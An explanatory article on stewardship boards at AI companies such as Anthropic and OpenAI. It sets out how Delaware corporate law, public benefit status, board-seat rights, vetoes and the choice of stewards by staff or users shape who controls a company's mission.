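# Stewardship boards in AI companies: how members, users, staff and partners can hold a company board to its purpose

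## What is a stewardship board, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A stewardship board is a body separate from a company's board of directors. It guards the company's purpose or represents the people the company affects, and it has a say in who becomes a director. The people who sit on it are called stewards. The term has no standard legal meaning, and such bodies go by other names, such as trust, foundation, council and independent board. The two best-known examples in artificial intelligence (AI) are the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT.

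Both companies have promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Such promises are common in business and often sincere, but they are harder to keep when doing so costs money, because the people who can replace a company's leaders are normally its investors. Writing the promise into the founding documents does not change who holds that power. A stewardship board gives some of the power to choose leaders to people other than investors.

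### Who normally controls a company

Shareholders own an ordinary company, a board of directors (the company board) oversees it, and a chief executive runs it day to day. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most for them. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the company board manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice that includes hiring and dismissing the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually dismiss any director, with or without a reason.

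A shareholder who dislikes the company's plans cannot simply order the board to change them, but shareholders can vote in different directors, who can then pick a different chief executive. Kustin, Chan and Johnstone-Louis, in *The Future of Corporate Ownership and Governance*, cite an international list of basic shareholder rights that includes both electing and removing directors and sharing in the profits, so the people who choose the board are also the people who receive the profits.

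Directors also have a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide, and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Judges apply these duties leniently to everyday decisions. They presume that directors acted in good faith and on proper information, and they do not second-guess a choice that has some rational business purpose. A board can therefore raise wages or give to charity, so long as it can connect the spending to the shareholders' eventual benefit. This gives a board a fair amount of freedom to pursue a mission that costs shareholders little. A written statement of purpose adds little to that freedom. Kustin and colleagues argue that such statements rarely change what a company does unless someone has settled who sets the purpose, how to measure it and what rights it creates.

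### The Craigslist case

A Delaware court set one limit on that leeway in 2010. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, was a for-profit company that ran largely as a community service. It charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. It had three shareholders: the founder Craig Newmark with 42.6%, the chief executive James Buckmaster with 29%, and the auction company eBay with 28.4%. eBay had bought its stake in 2004 for $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each.

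The shareholders' agreement allowed eBay to compete with Craigslist, and in June 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster asked it to sell its shares. When eBay refused, the two men used their powers as directors to take three steps, all on 1 January 2008:

- They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", a device that punishes anyone who builds up a large block of shares. It kept eBay from buying more stock and made its existing stake hard to sell in one piece.
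- They staggered the board, so that the three seats no longer came up for election together. Craigslist's voting rules let a shareholder pile all its votes on one candidate. With three seats open at once, a little over a quarter of the votes secures one of them; with a single seat open, it takes more than half. eBay lost its guaranteed director.
- They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave Craigslist the first right to buy its stock. Only they accepted, and eBay's holding shrank to 24.9%.

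In court, Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as protection for Craigslist's culture. They argued that after their deaths eBay might buy shares from their heirs, take control and run the site to maximise profit. Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, rejected the defence. He found no proof of a distinct culture that served shareholders, and concluded that the two men's real aim was to punish eBay for competing. He said he admired their public spirit, but held that they had chosen a for-profit form and taken an investor's money: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the poison pill and the share offer. He let the staggered board stand because the two men already controlled a majority of seats and had not used it to entrench themselves.

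*AI Governance*, a June 2026 analysis by the investment fund Variant, takes the case to mean that directors of an ordinary company may not put a mission ahead of shareholder returns. The ruling is somewhat narrower. Chandler applied a stricter test reserved for defensive measures, and nothing in the judgment stopped Newmark and Buckmaster from running a mostly free website for as long as they held the majority. Chandler noted that nobody could have objected if they had been the only shareholders. But they could not use their powers as directors to fix the company's character beyond their own lifetimes at another shareholder's expense. Founders who want a mission to outlast them face the same problem and need another legal tool.

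### What public benefit status adds

In 2013, Delaware lawmakers created the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter, its founding legal document, names at least one specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company board must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. If an investor complains that directors turned down revenue for the sake of the mission, the directors can now cite this statutory duty.

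So the form protects directors who want to honour the mission, but does much less to hold other directors to it. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed decision free of personal conflict, unless the decision is so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that discusses the mission at length and then chooses profit over it will nearly always meet this standard. Directors also owe no duty under these provisions to the people the mission is supposed to serve, who for an AI company may be everyone.

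Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private AI company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, an amount only founders and major investors hold. If the same company were listed, $2 million of stock would be enough.

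The statute does not specify what a winning plaintiff would get. Variant concludes that the only remedy is an order to change course, with no money damages. One provision supports this conclusion. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Delaware companies cannot excuse their directors from paying damages for those two faults. By Variant's count, no court had held a company to its public-benefit mission in the fifteen years since the first American statute of this type.

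Shareholders receive a report at least every two years. It must set out the company board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board uses to measure progress, the facts about progress by those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board itself chooses the objectives and standards. Outside certification is optional, and the company doesn't have to publish the report, so users, staff without shares and the general public may never see it.

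State officials have treated the balancing duty as too weak for at least one AI company. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's business become a PBC in 2025, they insisted that its directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a statement by critics of the restructuring.

### How a company leaves

Under current Delaware law, a PBC can also drop that status through an ordinary charter amendment. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the company board must adopt a resolution declaring the change advisable, and then the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve it. A class of shares votes separately if the amendment would harm its particular rights. Lawmakers rewrote this section, effective August 2026,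 but kept the basic majority requirement.

Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), an ordinary company needed approval from holders of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC. The legislature later dropped that rule and also made it easier to give up PBC status, which led law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon to ask what value the statute still has for a company.

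A company's charter can require a heightened vote, such as two-thirds, to change the mission, and removing that requirement then takes the same vote. Few companies have done this. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, collected the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, leaving out shell companies formed to make acquisitions. Four of them required a heightened vote to end PBC status or alter the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen required one to change different parts of the charter, so their lawyers plainly knew how to write such a clause.

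Nine of the nineteen companies had shares with unequal voting power, which can keep a founder with a mission in control, and more than half had either that or the heightened vote. Dammann notes that the form is young and that more experienced law firms tend to write stronger commitments, and concludes from the variety of designs that legislators should wait and see which ones work. That may be right for listed companies in general, but the sample is small and includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Dammann also examined only what charters contain, not how boards behaved when pursuing the mission became expensive.

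Even a supermajority requirement can have gaps. Variant describes how The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada in 2024 with a simple majority vote, because its two-thirds clause did not mention moving to another state.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how quietly the status can disappear. It started in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, a month later. Its stated purpose was a positive impact on society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained at the time that Nevada law obliged the company to obtain an outside assessment every year and publish a report; Variant found that it never published one. In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and gave up the status. According to the Future of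 Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), it made no announcement, and it was still describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had ceased to be one. The public could hardly object to a change it had not heard about.

Under the Delaware procedure, the amendment starts with a resolution of the company board. Shareholders who want to remove the mission therefore need directors willing to propose the change, and if someone other than the shareholders chooses those directors, a majority of the stock is not enough.

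### Five powers

A stewardship board is based on that point. It may hold one or more of five powers over the company, and its name doesn't indicate which.

| Power | What the stewards can do | What remains out of their hands |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion on a candidate or a decision | The company board can listen and go ahead anyway |
| Nominate | Propose candidates for director | Someone else can reject them |
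| Appoint | Put a director on the company board without anyone's consent | The director, once seated, uses his or her own judgment |
| Remove | Dismiss a director before the term ends | Another body may fill the empty seat |
| Veto | Block a named kind of decision, such as a sale of the company | Every decision that is not on the list |

A council that comments on products but has no part in choosing directors is not a stewardship board under this definition. Variant notes that a right to be consulted before the release of an AI model is not a veto, because the company's board can hear the objection and release the model anyway.

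Ordinary corporate law allows a company to give stewards the power to appoint directors. A Delaware charter can give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and only that class can then dismiss those directors without cause. A company can create a class with voting rights but almost no financial rights, and give those shares to stewards. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how Anthropic's trust works through shares of this type. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the entire board of OpenAI's operating company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). These powers can be subject to an override, which is a right of shareholders or others to change or abolish the stewardship board without its consent.

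No AI organisation appears to have a body called a stewardship board. The nearest wording is in a proposal for OpenAI in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* (Kelly, 2025), which suggested giving a "mission steward team" shares that carry extra votes and cannot be sold, and giving mission stewards a majority of the board seats. Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes a "stakeholder council" of experts and members of the public, which might hold a seat on an AI company's board or only have a contract with the company. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and civil-society groups, reserves equal numbers of seats on its governing board for companies and nonprofits in its bylaws, and has no separate body behind that board (Partnership on AI, *Transparency and Governance*).

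### Whose interests are at stake

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in what the company does. That includes investors, who want a return on their money. But investors already have votes, so the case for a stewardship board usually concerns the other stakeholders.

Members hold formal rights in an organisation, such as a vote in a cooperative, and want it to keep serving the purpose for which they joined. Few AI companies have members. Warwick Business School's *OpenAI do tech firms need a different governance model* recommends the company limited by guarantee, which has a board and members instead of shareholders. The British health insurer BUPA is an example.

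Users want an AI product that works, handles their data carefully and does not change or disappear without warning. Staff want good pay and secure jobs, and many also want a say in how others use what they build. Partners, the organisations that supply, fund, distribute or build on the company's products, want stable terms and reliable access. Communities want a share of the benefits and protection from harms they never agreed to, whether from an unsafe model or a data centre's demand for water and electricity.

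Some of these groups already have leverage without a board seat. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on AI companies, notes that workers directly affect how a system is designed and used, and that corporate partners can use their market power. The public is scattered and has neither advantage. Leverage is also a poor guide to whose judgment to trust. The Collective Intelligence Project sees AI staff as well placed to keep development responsible, yet warns that employees with large financial rewards at stake cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest.

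## How does a say over board seats give control over a company?

Stewards who choose a company's directors control it indirectly. A majority of the directors chooses the chief executive, who makes most of the decisions that outsiders notice, such as when to release a product and how many people work on its safety. The stewards' influence can fail at any of these steps. Delaware's Supreme Court has called shareholders' control "often latent and indirect", a phrase that Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted to the attorneys general reviewing OpenAI's plans. Stewards who hold their power through shares are in the same position.

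Stewards lose control over who sits on the board if someone else can reject their candidate, keep the old director in place or add seats.

Directors' power over the chief executive depends on votes. Under the Delaware Code, a board normally needs a majority of its directors for a quorum and acts by a majority of those present, so on a board of seven, three directors can carry a vote at a meeting of four. Directors in the minority can lose every vote. They may also be excluded from decisions, because a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee and the statute doesn't require it to include the directors the stewards chose. A charter can also give some directors more votes than others.

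The weak point in a board's control over the chief executive is usually information. Directors meet a few times a year, and the law protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A chief executive who decides what goes into those reports has a good deal of influence over what the board thinks. The board's main sanction is to fire the chief executive, but that does not always last. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. According to Variant, he was back five days later, and the directors who had fired him were no longer on the board.

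### A board of seven

Suppose a company board has seven directors with three-year terms. Two terms end at the first annual meeting, two at the second and three at the third. All seven directors joined before the stewards gained any power, and the stewards now have a say over each seat as its term ends. The table shows how many of the seven directors they will have chosen.

| Stewards' power | After first meeting | After second meeting | After third meeting |
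|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate, and others accept every candidate | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Nominate, others reject every candidate, and old directors stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nominate, others reject every candidate, and seats stay empty | 0 (five directors left) | 0 (three left) | 0 (none left) |
| Appoint | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Appoint, and remove their own choices | 2, replaceable at any time | 4, replaceable at any time | 7, replaceable at any time |
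| Appoint, remove any director and fill the empty seats | Up to 7 | Up to 7 | Up to 7 |

Stewards with appointing power fill two of the seven board seats at the first annual meeting, and the five old directors can still outvote the two new ones. The second meeting brings the stewards' total to four, which is enough to replace the chief executive if all four directors agree. Reaching four seats takes two years if the stewards' power begins the day after an annual meeting, but only about a year if it begins the day before. It hardly matters which group of seats comes up first, because any two successive groups add up to at least four.

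The power to nominate directors does not guarantee control of a company. If shareholders have to accept each candidate, their ability to refuse one depends on the voting rule. Under the Delaware Code's *Quorum and required vote for stock corporations*, the candidate with the most votes wins unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Shareholders can reject an unopposed candidate only if the company has adopted a stricter rule, such as a majority requirement.

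If shareholders can reject the stewards' candidates, they can keep the old directors in office, because by default a Delaware director serves until a successor takes over. If they reject two candidates in the first year and two more in the second, four directors whose terms have run out will carry on as before. Anyone who was content with the old board therefore gains from delay. The stewards will probably start to propose people they expect the shareholders to accept, who may not be the people they think best.

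Managers no longer gain from delay if seats become empty when directors' terms end. Directors can arrange this by signing resignations in advance. If the shareholders then reject every candidate, only three directors remain after the second meeting, one short of the four that a seven-seat board needs for a quorum. Managers need a working board, so they have a reason to settle with the stewards.

However, another default rule can undo this. Unless the charter or bylaws say otherwise, the remaining directors can fill vacancies themselves, even when there are too few of them for a quorum. The three old directors could fill the four empty seats, and the stewards would again have chosen nobody. Holders of at least a tenth of the voting stock could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an election instead, but the court need not agree, and the stewards might not own that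 much stock.

A charter can make delay work against the party that causes it. For example, it might let the stewards appoint someone outright once the shareholders have rejected two candidates or sixty days have passed. The shareholders would still have a chance to stop a bad candidate, but they would gain nothing by stalling.

The power to remove a director mostly affects how soon stewards can replace one. Without it, stewards who regret a choice may have to wait three years for the director's term to end. On a board with staggered terms like this one, shareholders can dismiss a director only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or a similar fault, unless the charter provides otherwise. Stewards who want to be able to dismiss a director for neglecting the mission therefore need a charter clause that allows it. With that clause, stewards who hold all the shares that elect the director can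 usually dismiss them by signing a written consent, without waiting for a meeting.

A power to remove every director, including those whom investors chose, would be far stronger. Just after the first annual meeting, the stewards could dismiss the five old directors. Under the default rule, the two new directors could then fill the five empty seats, giving the stewards a majority within a day. But if the charter let investors refill those seats, the stewards could keep dismissing the investors' replacements and never get a majority.

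While the old directors still hold a majority, they can delay the stewards' control by adding seats. If the bylaws set the size of the board and the directors can amend the bylaws, the five old directors can add two seats after the first meeting, fill them, and place them in the group whose terms expire last. The stewards then hold only four of nine seats after the second meeting and have to wait another year for a majority. A charter that fixes the number of directors prevents this, because changing the number then requires a charter amendment.

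### What directors owe, and what stewards can find out

Even if stewards appoint all seven directors, they cannot give the board orders. Directors owe duties to the company, no matter who appointed them, and must make an informed judgment about each decision. Stewards can explain what they want and decline to reappoint a director who ignores them.

Not For Private Gain concluded in its letter about OpenAI that the power to elect and fire directors would not be enough unless the charter also put the mission first. A PBC director has the same balancing duty whether elected by a nonprofit or an investor. Directors elected by OpenAI's nonprofit might therefore decide in a particular case that their duty required them to put profit first. The nonprofit could dismiss them, but their successors would face the same facts and the same duty.

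A clause of that kind would certainly help, but the argument probably overstates how often the duty dictates a director's decision. The duty is so lenient that it will seldom compel a director to choose either profit or the mission, so it matters a great deal who the director is. For the same reason, a director who disappoints the stewards has usually broken no law, and the stewards can do little except replace that director.

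To decide whether to reappoint a director, stewards need to know what that person did in closed board meetings, so they need the minutes, the votes and the papers the board saw. Stewards who hold shares have a right to inspect company records if they make a written demand under oath and show a proper purpose. The Delaware Code's list of these records includes board minutes and materials that directors received. It does not normally include a safety test that managers never showed the board, though stewards may need to see that test. A court can order the company to produce more, but only if the shareholder proves a compelling need.

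Directors have much wider access to records than shareholders do, and whether they may pass on what they learn depends on how they got their seats. In 2023, funds affiliated with the investor Carl Icahn, which owned less than 2% of the gene-sequencing company Illumina, nominated three candidates for its board, and shareholders elected one. The new director gave the funds confidential documents, which they used to draft a lawsuit against other Illumina directors. *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (Weinstein, Richter and de Wied) explains why the Court of Chancery ruled in January 2024 that the director was not entitled to share them. A director may share confidential information with a shareholder who has a right, by contract or through voting power, to put that director on the board, but the Icahn funds had only nominated theirs.

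The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) contrasts the ruling with one from a year earlier, in which investors with their own designee on a board counted as insiders even for the company's confidential legal advice. So stewards who can appoint directors can probably hear from them in confidence. Those who can only nominate directors should not count on it and need a written agreement that entitles them to information. Stewards who can appoint would be wise to get one too, because otherwise they will be judging directors on what the directors choose to tell them.

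### Securing the power

A policy that promises the stewards some seats gives them little protection, because the board can rewrite its own policies. A contract is firmer, but courts have sometimes invalidated such contracts. The investment bank Moelis had an agreement that required its board to get the founder's consent before taking various actions. Delaware's Court of Chancery invalidated important parts of it in February 2024. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2026 because the shareholder had brought the challenge almost nine years late (Rappaport, Lindemuth and Shapiro, 2026, *How Del. High Court's Moelis Reversal Fits Into DExit Debate*). The stewards' power is safer in the charter, because the Delaware Code expressly allows a charter to depart from the rule that the board manages the company.

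The usual method is a separate class of shares with the right to elect certain directors, as at Anthropic. Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware Code gives the holders of that class their own vote on any charter amendment that would change the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights" for the worse. If the stewards own the whole class, they can block an amendment that takes away their right to elect directors, even if every other shareholder supports it.

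A class vote protects only the powers that the charter gives to a particular class of shares. In *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (Seitz, 2024), two companies had amended their charters to shield officers from some claims for damages, without asking the holders of their non-voting shares. Those holders argued that they deserved a class vote because they had lost a power to sue. The court disagreed, because the right to sue officers comes with owning any share. Seitz relied on a 1942 case in which a company increased the number of shares in one class, which diluted the votes and dividends of its common shareholders. The common shareholders got no class vote, because the rights of their shares had not changed, only their position relative to other shares.

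This reasoning could hurt stewards who have the right to elect a fixed number of directors. Suppose the charter of the seven-seat company lets their class elect "four directors", and the other shareholders later vote to enlarge the board to eleven. The stewards still elect four, so they may have no class vote on a change that turns their majority into a minority. The same could happen if an amendment gave each of the other directors two votes. A right to elect directors who together hold a majority of the board's votes would guard against both changes. The stewards' votes within their own class could also be diluted if the company issued more shares of that class to someone else. Increasing the authorised number of those shares normally requires a class vote, but a charter can waive this vote.

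Requiring a supermajority vote of all shareholders for amendments also helps stewards who have sympathetic investors, because under a two-thirds rule, holders of slightly more than a third of the votes can block an amendment.

### Ways around it

Class votes and heightened votes usually apply to charter amendments, but a company can often get the same result through a different kind of transaction. The Trade Desk's 2024 move from Delaware to Nevada is a recent example. Its charter required two-thirds of the votes to amend certain articles. In September its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation, with a new charter that was inconsistent with some of those articles. Jeff Green, the co-founder and chief executive, controlled about 49% of the votes. He needed about 2% of the remaining votes to reach a simple majority, but would have needed more than a third of them to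 reach two-thirds.

A shareholder sued to enforce the higher threshold and lost. Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, applied a Delaware doctrine called independent legal significance. Under this doctrine, a company that follows the rules for one type of transaction does not need the larger vote that another type would require to reach the same result. The two-thirds clause covered amendments, and conversions fall under a separate section of the statute that requires a majority vote.

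Drafters have known about this gap for decades. In a 1989 case, preferred shareholders had no class vote on a merger that replaced their shares, because their charter mentioned only amendments. In a 1992 case, the words "or otherwise" alone were not enough to give shareholders a vote. In 1998 another group did get one, because their charter covered changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Delaware courts expect lawyers to know these decisions, and Fioravanti treated the missing words in The Trade Desk's charter as a choice. For companies incorporated before August 2022, the statute extends restrictions on mergers to conversions, but a newer company should name conversions explicitly in its charter.

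The 1989 case was about a class vote, so stewards face the same risk that a merger could eliminate their shares without their consent. The company could also sell its business to a new company that has no stewards. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter, holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve such a sale.

But these transactions also need the board's approval. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter, for instance, directors must approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. The seven-seat company is therefore most exposed before its second annual meeting. Once the stewards have chosen four directors, the other three cannot send a merger to the shareholders unless one of the four joins them.

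Some changes need no shareholder vote. In 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI company with PBC status. Variant notes that the company survived with its stated purpose, but most of the people who were supposed to pursue that purpose had left.

Finally, someone can replace the stewards. Section 242(b)(2) protects a class of shares regardless of who holds them, and anyone who can choose the stewards can indirectly choose the directors. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board with legal powers over its social mission for twenty-five years, until a new parent company removed the independent directors in late 2025. Besides drafting the share rights, a founder has to settle who can appoint and dismiss the stewards.

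### Board seats compared with vetoes

A veto works faster than the power to appoint directors. Suppose managers plan to release an AI model in six weeks and the stewards think it is unsafe. A veto over releases above a stated level of risk would let the stewards stop it. If they can only appoint directors, they have to persuade the current board, and in the seven-seat example it may take them two years to appoint a majority.

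Board seats give stewards a say in more decisions than a veto does. Directors vote on budgets, pay, strategy and the choice of chief executive, and they can deal with questions that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its charter. A veto only lets stewards block decisions on a set list. They can use it to stop the sale of the company, but not to make the company hire more safety researchers. A veto is also little use against a gradual change of direction, where no single decision is large enough to be on the list.

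Courts also tend to read such lists strictly. Fioravanti cites the case of the games company Activision, whose charter had a clause about any "merger, business combination, or similar transaction". When Activision bought a holding company that controlled 38% of its stock, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the clause did not apply, because an inert holding company was not a business. Variant recommends conditions that a court can check against the facts, such as whether a model has passed a named safety evaluation. It also reports that investors accept a veto over a defined list more readily than an open-ended one, although any veto reduces the number of possible buyers for the company. Variant invests in start-ups, so it knows what investors will accept but also has a financial interest in the matter.

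Stewards also need to know that a decision is coming. Directors will see a planned release if it appears in the board papers. Stewards outside the board may learn of it too late, unless the company must give them notice and wait for an answer.

A veto is especially useful to stewards who are still waiting for their seats. In the seven-seat company, they could ask for a veto over charter amendments, mergers, conversions, sales of the whole business and changes in the size of the board. This would prevent the old directors from dismantling the arrangement before the second annual meeting. Few companies have such a complete arrangement. In June 2026 Variant looked for AI labs that had both a secure mission veto and a controlling body with no financial interest in a sale, and found none.

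## Who should choose the stewards: members, users, staff, partners or communities?

A company's founder usually picks the first stewards, because there is nobody else to do it. After that, the simplest rule is to let the sitting stewards choose their successors. This prevents investors and managers from packing the board, but it also prevents anyone else from bringing in new people, and stewards who have grown too comfortable with management will probably choose successors who feel the same. To avoid this, the founder can give some or all of the seats to the groups that the company affects.

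Members, users, staff, partners or communities could elect stewards, who then choose directors, or they could elect directors themselves. Almost all the evidence comes from direct elections of directors, since few companies have stewards of any kind. That evidence is still useful because the practical problems are much the same. Somebody has to decide who may vote and who may stand, and managers may try to influence both decisions.

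### Staff

Staff are the easiest group to organise, because the company has a list of them and many know each other well enough to judge the candidates. They also know things outsiders don't, such as whether a safety team had enough time to test a model, or whether managers softened a report before the board saw it. A steward elected by staff can therefore give the stewardship board information that has not passed through the chief executive.

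Staff stewards' main conflict of interest is pay. A researcher with several million dollars in unsold shares stands to lose money if the company delays a profitable release. Staff stewards also depend on managers for their jobs, so they need protection against dismissal. Someone also has to define "staff". The Collective Intelligence Project wants the widest possible range of staff, from elite engineers to quality testers and support workers. A vote limited to employees would still exclude the contractors who rate AI models' answers.

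Most research on worker representation comes from Europe, especially Germany, where workers elect some of the people who oversee their company, a system called codetermination. A German stock corporation has an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executive board and can dismiss it. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). In larger companies they elect half, but shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote. Staff in any workplace with at least five employees may also elect a works council, which shares decisions on matters such as working hours, monitoring and dismissal procedures. About 40% of German workers have one.

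Some economists expected codetermination, which gives workers seats on company boards, to reduce investment. Once investors have paid for a factory, they cannot easily take their money back, so workers with board seats could demand higher wages and leave the investors with a poor return. Investors who expected this would put in less money to begin with. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would shrink the country's capital stock and reduce output.

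Companies with worker representatives on their boards differ in size, age and industry from those without, so it is hard to isolate the representatives' effect by comparing the two groups. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) avoids this problem by using a change in German law. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep a third of their supervisory board seats for workers. Those founded after that date needed worker seats only if they grew past 500 employees. Companies founded shortly before and shortly after the deadline should otherwise be similar, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the worker seats.

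The economists compared wages in the two groups, using social security records that cover the whole German workforce. They also looked at limited liability companies founded in the same years, whose rules did not change. If older limited liability companies also paid more than slightly younger ones, company age rather than worker seats would explain the difference.

They found no effect on wages. The estimate was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 4%. In American studies, the wage premium from union membership is usually 10% to 20%. Worker seats also made no difference to wage inequality within companies or to the share of revenue that went to workers.

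Investment did not fall either, and may have risen. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an early version of the study, reported that companies with worker seats had 40% to 50% more long-term capital. In their 2026 review, Jäger and Schoefer mention only "slightly higher capital intensity". The study is good evidence against the prediction that investment would collapse, but the early figure is not a reliable guide to the size of any gain.

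Later studies mostly had similar results. In 1991 Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation, and left each company to negotiate the form with its staff. The resulting arrangements often served to share information and carried little formal power. Wages rose slightly and labour productivity rose by more. A study of French companies that added worker directors in 2015 found similar effects, although French labour relations are much more hostile. Jäger and Schoefer also describe a comparison of ten major reforms across 14 European countries between 1960 and 2019. It found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or national income per head, but such country-level estimates are imprecise and could miss a moderate effect.

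Jäger and Schoefer first explain these small effects by the fact that workers nearly always hold a minority of seats, so shareholders can outvote them. They add that many European workers already had an informal say, and that unions and labour law may already deal with the problems that board seats would address.

The findings weaken the objection that giving staff a few board seats at an AI company would deter investment, but they don't show what would happen if staff chose a majority of the directors. The 1994 comparison also depends on companies with fewer than 500 employees, because larger ones had worker seats regardless of when they were founded. The leading AI companies are well above that size. The studies measured wages, investment and productivity, but didn't test whether worker representatives keep a company to its purpose when doing so costs money.

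Staff can also get votes through their shares. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it created class B shares with ten votes each, while ordinary class A shares had one. The company told investors that only employees and directors could acquire and hold class B shares. The Collective Intelligence Project presented this as a model for AI companies and expected employees to gain majority control of the board over time.

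Ginkgo Bioworks' *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that founders held most of the voting power attached to its class B shares. In April 2026, class B shares carried about 63% of the votes in the company, and their holders alone elected a quarter of the directors. Four founders held about 91% of class B, which gave them 58% of all the votes, while the other class B holders had less than 6% between them. Both candidates for the class B seats that year were founders, the chief executive and the president.

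Class B's share of the votes has also been falling. It was about 69% in August 2024, based on the share counts that Ginkgo Bioworks (2024) reported. One likely reason is that employees sell shares when they need money, and outside buyers cannot hold class B. Votes attached to shares go to whoever has the most shares and can afford to keep them, which in a young company usually means the founders. The same risk exists wherever a company gives staff votes through a class of stock. Share structures can also get complicated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in Anthropic's plan for a stock-market listing. If the aim is to represent staff, one vote per person is a better rule.

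The voting procedure can cause trouble too. In July 2026 a union at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, asked for recognition after a supermajority of employees had signed union cards. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the foundation refused and called for a secret ballot under the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said some employees had felt pressured because the organisers could see who had signed. The union answered that the delay would give the foundation time to campaign against it. Both worries are reasonable and would apply to the election of a staff steward. A company can deal with them by writing rules, before anyone knows who the candidates are, that require a secret ballot run by an outsider on a short timetable.

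### Users

Users see what an AI product does in practice, including failures its developers never thought to test for. They also far outnumber staff. But most have little reason to study a company's affairs, and their interests differ from the public's. A user may want a cheaper model with fewer restrictions, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

Facebook ran the largest experiment in user voting. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its terms. It promised to follow the result if at least 30% of users took part, and otherwise to treat it as advisory.

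When Facebook held its first vote, in April 2009, it had about 200 million users, so a binding result required 60 million votes. Turnout was 0.32%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three-quarters of voters chose the new terms, which Facebook also preferred, and the company said it would accept the result anyway. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that the company also promised a lower threshold for future votes. Researchers had already called the process "democracy theatre" meant to ward off criticism.

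The threshold was still 30% in 2012. A vote in June of that year drew 342,632 people, according to The Daily Dot. In November Facebook proposed further changes, including an end to user votes, and more than 20,000 user comments triggered the last vote. Schrage (2012) announced the result for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote*. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. With more than a billion users, Facebook needed about 300 million votes for a binding result, so it adopted the changes the next day.

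Observers disagreed about why turnout was low. Schaeffer, writing at the Oxford Internet Institute during one of the 2012 votes, argued that Facebook had designed the process to fail, because it notified only the two million people who followed its governance page. Schrage said Facebook had notified users of the final vote by email and in their news feeds. Even if every user had seen a notice, a vote on long legal documents probably would not have reached 30% turnout. The rule also counted everyone who did not vote as a supporter of management.

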